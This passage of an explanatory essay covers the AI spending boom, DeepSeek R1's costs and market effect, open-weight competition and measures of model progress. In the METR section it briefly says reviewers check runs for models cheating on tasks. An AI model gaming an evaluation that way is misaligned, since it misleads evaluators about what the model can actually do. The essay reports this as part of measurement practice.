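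The model is a good argument against the view that a crash proves investors were irrational, but it is a much weaker defense of spending $740 billion in a year. Pástor and Veronesi assume that trying out the technology costs nothing and uses a negligible amount of capital. In the example above, a company that skipped the trial and built at full scale would spend $100 million for income worth $7.5 million on average. Data centers on today's scale look more like the $100 million project than the $1 million trial, although their owners have already learned a lot from earlier ones.

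### The cost of building too little

The companies doing the spending say that holding back would be riskier. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would rather "misspend a couple hundred billion dollars" than be late to superintelligence, according to *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (Paoli, 2025).

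Suppose unneeded data centers would cost a company $200 billion, and being caught without needed ones would cost it $1 trillion in lost business. If *p* is the chance that it will need them, it should build when

*p × $1,000 billion > (1 − p) × $200 billion*

which is true for any *p* above one in six. A chief executive could think that the data centers will probably be a waste and still be right to order them.

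The $1 trillion figure is the weak point of this argument, because much of what a latecomer loses goes to a rival. The same prize can therefore persuade four companies to build when only one can win it. For an investor who owns shares in all four, as most pension funds do, part of the spending only moves profit from one holding to another. Zuckerberg's version also depends on superintelligence being within reach. LeCun, who long worked for him, doubts that language models can achieve it.

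### A bubble that leaves something behind

In August 2025 Altman told reporters that the AI market was in a bubble, in which "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth". He still expected AI to be a huge net gain for the economy, Paoli reports. At a conference in Turin that October, Bezos called AI an "industrial bubble", unlike a financial bubble such as the 2008 banking crisis. He said investors in industrial bubbles fund good and bad ideas alike, and society keeps the inventions that work. His examples were the drugs that came out of the 1990s biotech boom and the fiber-optic cable that outlasted many of the companies that laid it, according to Female Invest's *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as ‘good’ kind of bubble*.

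The economist Carlota Perez developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides a technological revolution into two phases. During installation, excited investors pay for far more infrastructure than anyone can yet use profitably, and a crash usually follows. During deployment, businesses and governments learn to use what the investors built, and the gains spread through the economy. Wang and Chen apply her idea of an installation phase to AI.

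Bankruptcy helps because it makes the infrastructure cheap. If a network cost $100 and its owner needs an 8 percent annual return, the network has to earn $8 a year after expenses. Someone who buys it for $20 needs only $1.60 and can cut prices until people find uses for it. J.P. Morgan Private Bank notes that in British railways and in fiber, new entrants profited after the first investors lost heavily. But IBM, Microsoft and Amazon entered their markets early and kept their positions.

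#### Chips are not railway tracks

This argument works best for things that last, such as cables. A server that lasts five years and sits idle for three has only two years of use left. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, raised this objection in December 2025, saying companies had to use all of their AI equipment within five years because after that "you've got to throw it away and refill it" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *Bank of America predicts an ‘air pocket,’ not an AI bubble*).

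Defenders can reply that the buildings, power supply and grid connections will outlive the chips. Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt data center imply that servers account for about $21 billion of the $38 billion up-front cost. The remaining roughly $17 billion includes networking equipment, which also ages, so more than half of the money buys equipment that could be nearly worthless after a crash lasting a few years. The rest would still be useful, especially the power, since some finished data centers have stood idle because they lacked a grid connection.

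A better argument may be that the spending produces know-how that would outlast a crash. Public biotech companies had lost more than $40 billion in total by 2004, but they left behind valuable drugs and the knowledge of how to make them. An AI crash would similarly leave behind trained engineers, better algorithms and models that people could keep using. It is hard to say what these would be worth, or whether society would have got them for less money without a bubble.

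### How far the comparisons go

People usually compare AI with technologies that produced famous bubbles, which makes a bubble look inevitable. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, of the University of Maryland, tried to avoid this bias in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) by studying 58 technologies, including some that had no bubble. They found that bubbles were more likely when nobody knew how a technology would make money, when investors could buy "pure-play" companies that depended on it, when many investors were novices, and when the technology came with a compelling story about the future.

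AI fits most of this description. The main exception used to be that there were few pure plays, because much of the spending came from companies that also sell advertising, software or groceries. Goldman Sachs also found it reassuring that a few established companies dominated AI. That has become less true since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions indicate where a bubble is likely to form, but they can't establish that a particular price is too high.

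The British railway boom suggests that investors can lose heavily even when an industry's revenue grows quickly. The length of track nearly quadrupled between 1843 and 1853, while revenue per mile stayed flat or fell, according to J.P. Morgan Private Bank. Total revenue therefore grew nearly fourfold at most, and many investors still lost heavily. Rapid growth in AI revenue is good for investors only if it keeps pace with the cost of the equipment.

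The comparison with the fiber boom favors AI most. By mid-2001, American telecom companies had installed 39 million miles of fiber. Only 10 percent of it carried any traffic, and that part was running at about 10 percent of its capacity, so the industry was using about 1 percent of its total capacity. AI chips are busy, as Huang often points out, and The Next Web adds that hyperscalers use much of their computing power themselves, whereas fiber companies built for customers they had yet to find.

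But slow demand only partly explains the fiber glut. Engineers also learned to send many more signals down each strand, so the same traffic needed less cable. Similarly, better software could let a lab train or run an equally good model with far fewer AI chips. In January 2025, investors suddenly feared that a Chinese company had done this.

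## DeepSeek and the market fall of January 2025

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. DeepSeek also sold access to R1 for a small fraction of OpenAI's price, and it had reported training the underlying model for less than $6 million. On January 27, Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value.

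### How DeepSeek saved computing power

DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. Most of the savings were in V3. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token.

It can do this because it is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps process every token. V3 keeps most of its parameters in small networks called experts, with 256 in most layers. For each token, a router picks the eight that match it best, and one further expert processes every token. V3 therefore needs about as much computing per token as a model with 37 billion parameters, but has room to learn much more.

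Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and the chips that hold them idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the experts' scores after each training step, slightly lowering those of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones. These adjustments affected only which experts the router picked, not how V3 combined their results.

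DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors are larger, but chips process such numbers faster and need less memory for them. A language model writes each new token by looking up stored data about all the earlier ones. V3 compresses this data, which makes the model cheaper to run. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* that this reduces the memory needed for the data by about 93 percent.

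#### Learning from checkable answers

The extra training that produced R1 was mainly reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simplest version, which DeepSeek called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or by running code on test cases. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward with the average for the group:

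*advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

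R1-Zero had no human-written solutions to copy during this stage of training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human contestant, though Apple's researchers later suspected that those questions had leaked into models' training data. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it picked up habits such as checking its work and trying another approach. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added readable examples and several more rounds of training to make R1.

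This weakens the argument that progress must stop when human text runs out, since the model improved greatly without more of it. But it also fits Karpathy's warning about letting a second model grade the attempts. DeepSeek avoided such grading for reasoning tasks. It had no better option for general questions, which have no checkable answer, but it used these grades only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

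### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final stage of training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

*2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million*

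Many people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost. Epoch AI checked the reported figure by estimating the computation required. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At full speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done this in about 12 days. They took about 55, so they ran at less than a quarter of their capacity. Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was believable and, if anything, high for a model of this design.

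However, DeepSeek wrote that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, data collection and the price of the chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, Amodei estimated that 50,000 similar chips cost around $1 billion. At that price, 2,048 of them would cost about $41 million.

The $5.576 million also excludes the step from V3 to R1, which Epoch AI estimated at the time had cost about $1 million. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) cites a peer-reviewed account in Nature from September 2025 that put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at only $294,000. The two official figures total less than $6 million, compared with an estimated $79 million for GPT-4's training run and $192 million for that of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

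As a company, DeepSeek spent far more than the $6 million figure for V3. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. They estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the V3 figure, and that operating them cost another $944 million. They compared the $6 million to a single item on a product's bill of materials. Their total is a loose estimate and includes chips that High-Flyer used for trading or that DeepSeek used to serve customers.

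The smaller figure is roughly what it would cost to repeat V3's training once someone knows how, so it is the relevant one for a lab worried about new competitors. The larger figure is closer to what it took to develop V3 in the first place, and it matters more for Nvidia, whose sales depend on how many chips a lab buys in total.

DeepSeek may also have saved money by learning from its rivals' models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that on January 29 OpenAI suggested DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", that is, trained its own model on their output. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of the data came from OpenAI. If they were right, DeepSeek's costs show how cheaply a company can follow the leading models, but are a poor guide to the cost of developing more advanced ones.

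### A month-old number and a one-day fall

DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure in December 2024, and it released R1 on January 20. Nvidia's shares rose that week, after the announcement of the Stargate data-center project, then fell sharply on Monday, January 27.

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, cites market commentary that investors reacted only after outside analyses and figures on R1's popularity had circulated. Fortune (2025) reported that talk of a cheap model running on less advanced chips had spread over the weekend. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to the Monday. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. Amodei suspected that people noticed R1 mainly because they could see its reasoning, which was hidden in o1. He thought V3 was the real innovation and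 should have caught their attention a month earlier.

By January 27, investors had much better reason to believe that the model was good than when the technical report came out, because millions of people had since tried it. That could explain the delay even if share prices quickly reflect all public information, and even if investors had learned nothing new about the model's cost.

Nvidia fell 17 percent that day. Nusca (2025) called it the largest one-day loss of value for any company in US history. Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell 17.4 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market Over China's Low-Cost, High-Quality AI Development*. Hansen and Alpert (2025) reported in *AI Stock Rout* that utilities, which had expected to sell power to data centers, fell too. But the S&P 500 lost only 1.5 percent. Among the companies that buy the chips, Alphabet fell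 4.2 percent and Microsoft 2.1 percent, while Amazon rose slightly and Meta gained 1.9 percent. Meta uses its AI chips mainly for its own products, so cheaper AI looked likely to lower its costs.

Nvidia's shares rose about 9 percent the next day but were still about 10 percent below Friday's price. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported the view on Wall Street that the reaction was "overdone". It may have been, but a small change in investors' expectations can cause a fall of 17 percent. With a discount rate of 8 percent, an asset loses 17 percent of its value if investors cut their forecast of long-run growth from 5 percent a year to 4.4 percent.

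#### Who gained

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, looked for companies that benefited, using an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected without it. US companies highly exposed to generative AI did 1.2 percent better than companies with little exposure. The effect was stronger for companies that were short of money and for companies with secrets to protect, which could now run a good model on their own computers.

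The result supports EconoFact's idea of a profitability bust, in which the gains from AI go to its users rather than its builders. But it measures what investors expected, not what the companies later earned. Other news was also moving share prices because it was earnings season, so Taboga does not attribute any particular part of the fall to DeepSeek.

### Whether the cost was a surprise

Amodei called Nvidia's fall "baffling" because he thought V3's cost was in line with the usual trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability had been falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 worse than the American models by about another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have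 been normal. Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, which fits his range for Sonnet.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and the factor of two is his own judgment. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also thought DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency.

The price to customers is harder to explain as part of a trend. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, 27 times as much. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only 130 days before R1. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls about 66 percent a quarter at first. At that rate, the price would fall nearly fivefold in 130 days, much less than the 27-fold difference between o1 and R1.

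Epoch AI attributed the price difference to OpenAI charging a large markup and DeepSeek almost none. Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They pointed out that Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 with little fuss. If they were right, R1 was a better sign of shrinking profit margins than of a technical breakthrough, and it gave investors in labs more reason to worry than investors in Nvidia.

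#### Thirteen times cheaper every year

Prices kept falling after R1. Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. On average, that cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

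The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older, from 75-fold a year at first to less than fivefold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a lab can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for real work, and prices can also fall because a company accepts losses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

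Either rate undermines Covello's claim that AI would stay expensive. A 13-fold yearly decline would close his sixfold gap between the cost of AI and the cost of people in about eight months, and a fivefold decline would close it in just over a year.

Acemoglu's estimate of small economic gains holds up better. Roodman and Bye measure a fall of more than 90 percent a year in the price of computing for a given task, far faster than Acemoglu allowed for, but computing is only part of the cost of adopting AI. If it is half, making computing free would halve the total cost, and no further savings could come from computing.

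### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Many investors concluded from DeepSeek's efficiency that if good models needed far fewer chips, companies had ordered too many chips, data centers and power plants. These investors feared a repeat of the fiber-optic glut.

Optimists replied with an argument from 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Better engines made steam power cheaper, so people found many more uses for it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited Jevons at the time of the market fall and predicted that the use of AI would soar.

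Whether the argument works depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call elasticity. If the price falls by a factor of *k*,

*new spending = old spending × k^(elasticity − 1)*

If the price falls to a tenth and the elasticity of demand is 1.3, people use 20 times as much and total spending doubles. If the elasticity is 0.7, they use five times as much and spending halves. Jevons's effect therefore appears only if the elasticity is above 1, and nobody could know in January 2025 whether it was.

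Amodei expected spending to rise for a somewhat different reason. He said that when training becomes more efficient, labs spend the savings on training better models, because better models are worth so much more. For example, if a discovery cut the cost of training a model that can do 40 percent of coding tasks from $10 million to $5 million, a lab would spend the $5 million it saved on training a better one. He predicted that American labs would adopt DeepSeek's techniques and still spend billions of dollars.

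#### What companies did next

Companies did not cut their orders. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet and Amazon announced capital expenditure of about $75 billion and $100 billion for 2025, both well above the year before. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend more than $740 billion in 2026. Patel and colleagues wrote on January 31, 2025 that demand for DeepSeek's models was already affecting prices for Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

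AI use grew much faster than spending on chips. Taboga estimated that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic and was gaining customers, so the figure probably overstates the growth in total use.

Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice". The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests, because models also became more capable, and agents use many more tokens than chatbots do. People might have bought far more AI even at the old prices. The figures do show that the prediction of falling demand for chips was wrong for at least a year and a half.

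The buyers may still not earn their money back, since buying more chips raises the revenue they need. Jevons's argument also may not apply to the next improvement, because the elasticity could fall below 1 once people have found most of the profitable uses.

DeepSeek's kind of progress hurts chip owners less, in one respect, than the yearly release of better chips. A new chip makes old ones less valuable, whereas many software improvements also work on chips that are already running. If software lets a chip produce twice as many tokens and the price per token halves, the chip's owner earns as much as before, unless the extra tokens can't be sold or competition pushes the price down further.

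### How far ahead the closed models are

R1 also raised doubts about whether labs had a "moat", an advantage that would protect their profits from competitors. Since anyone could run R1, its price could not stay far above the cost of renting chips. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days. OpenAI also released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31.

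Amodei thought the threat would fade. Labs had just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a small budget still bought large gains, and several companies could make a good reasoning model. He expected this to change quickly once labs began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues also expected rivals to need longer to catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index of benchmarks to when the open-weight model's weights became public. R1 was 130 days behind. In 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it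 was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks each model can complete. Barry put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka notes that labs may also have better models that they haven't released. Still, none of these estimates suggests that the closed models have pulled far ahead, as Amodei expected them to.

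Distillation may be part of the reason. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Taboga describes the claims as contested and thinks copying has limits. A model that imitates another's answers is trained only on situations the other model encountered, so it may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, which matters most in long tasks.

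#### A short lead can still be worth money

Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 percent of OpenRouter's traffic when R1 came out and 62 percent a year later, so R1 itself seems to have taken little business from them. Their share then fell to 23 percent by July 2026, but total traffic had grown so much that theirs was still nearly 40 times its January 2025 level.

The four labs' share of spending was probably much larger than their share of traffic. A study of OpenRouter that Taboga cites found that, in mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices still held in July 2026 and the rest of the traffic went to open models, the four labs would have collected about 70 percent of what customers spent. According to Taboga, closed models cost more because customers are buying a service that also includes tools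 that work with the model, reliable access and a company they can hold to a contract.

Some customers do leave the leading labs. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks open models are less of a threat than they look because the leading labs' models are rapidly getting cheaper too. Lower prices help the labs keep customers, but not necessarily revenue. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year, a lab has to sell 13 times as much of it to earn the same, unless it has something better to offer by then.

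### When Moonshot released Kimi K3

Chinese labs released several more open-weight models in 2025, but none caused a comparable fall in share prices. The next large reaction came in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model ranked third on a widely used index of benchmarks, and Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi K3 used a lot of tokens, so running the full index cost only 29 percent less than with OpenAI's model.

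Taboga compared share prices around the two releases.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese lab) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount after Kimi K3 as after R1, but the heaviest losses moved from chipmakers to rival Chinese labs. In Taboga's interpretation, R1 made investors doubt that a good model needs so many chips, while Kimi K3 added another capable seller at roughly the existing price. Alibaba and Tencent, which also make open-weight models but have other large businesses, lost less than 2 percent. This fits Cahn's argument that competition can take the profit out of AI, at least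 for companies that have little else to sell.

The comparison is rough, because chip shares were already falling in July 2026 and the conflict between the US and Iran had flared up again. Zhipu and MiniMax weren't listed in January 2025, so nobody can say how their shares would have reacted to R1. Moonshot's experience is easier to interpret. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, it had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

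## Whether progress in the models has slowed

By most measurements, AI models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. The gains are largest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less certain in work that depends on judgment. Sceptics were right for a while that gains from pretraining had slowed. OpenAI's models barely got better at predicting text between early 2023 and late 2025, but in 2026 they improved about seven times as fast.

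### From one hour to 27

Tests with a fixed list of questions go out of date quickly, because the best models soon answer nearly all of them correctly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (For two people who needed one hour and four hours, that is two hours.) A model then attempts the task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

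*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / H)^b)*

H is the time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is H long, the chance is one half.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two numbers make *b* about 0.8, and the same curve then gives 99 percent success only on tasks of about half a minute, compared with two minutes under Ord's constant-risk formula. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

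In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours late that year and Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours in February 2026. By then METR had too few long tasks to tell the best models apart, and the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

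METR therefore built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months, or a little over threefold a year. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, though the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of labs' computing budgets, but growth had not slowed by November.

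The growth rate of the models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those estimates could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into one of 12 or 62 hours.

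*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the growth before 2025 less impressive, but all the growth since then has been above 30 minutes.

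#### What the horizon leaves out

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take METR's contractors, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. The contractors also start each task without knowing the project, so they take longer than an employee who already knows it. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do three days of an employee's work.

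Narayanan's worry about unpredictable failure applies to some of these tasks but not all. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest, and a customer would not know in advance which group a task belonged to.

The biggest omission is work that no program can grade. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

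Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had too little early data on the fourth measure to rule out acceleration there too.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people who extrapolate METR's trend greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He calculates that the task lengths they give for 80 percent success are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own research and 41 times those in Google's. He uses horizons that forecasters inferred from a benchmark index, not METR's own measurements. But METR also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work.

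### Problems nobody had solved

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

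Some of the other scores from that launch need more careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do. The software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI used its own setup, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. With the test's default setup, the same model scored 62.7 percent. Willison also reports that GPT-6 Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

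Open problems are better evidence than any benchmark, because nobody can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet. AI solved several famous ones in late 2026:

- On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing that work.
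- On November 24, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits. The number of arithmetic steps it needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts this among the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI solved the other one the same day.
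- On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, and proof-checking programs accepted a formal version, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only handle cases close to their training examples. They also show why LeCun's argument about accumulating errors fails in mathematics. One wrong step makes a long proof useless, but a proof checker finds the bad step, and the agents can try again repeatedly. With 10,000 agents, thousands of attempts can fail before one succeeds. Lawyers and managers have no such checker, so the same method may not work nearly as well for them.

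### Pretraining stalled, then sped up

The sceptics' main argument was about pretraining, and outsiders had little recent data on it until November 2026. That month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model is the model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured the losses on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

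GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40 percent), and a model with a loss of about 0.76 (47 percent) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (roughly 50 percent).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the 2020 scaling law holds for this data, then from a starting loss of 0.9, the slower rate corresponds to effective computing power growing roughly 1.6-fold a year, and the faster rate to roughly 45-fold growth. Epoch AI estimated the usual trend at twelvefold a year. By these rough estimates, OpenAI's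 pretraining was well below trend for years and then well above it.

OpenAI's slow progress in pretraining after GPT-4 supports the sceptics. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training, especially the shift to reasoning models. Sutskever's remark in December 2024 that pretraining "as we know it" would end fairly described his old company at the time, but OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

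In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says the new figures support his claim from the year before that pretraining was still improving but had become boring. He would like to see the losses plotted against computing power. That graph would show whether OpenAI got the improvement by using more computing power or by finding better methods, and Ord's argument depends on which it was.

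Ord himself suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can change the score. The figures also cover only one company's models on one kind of text.

#### Acceleration or catching up

A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI was catching up. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI applied a backlog of ideas and spare computing power within a few months, and the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out.

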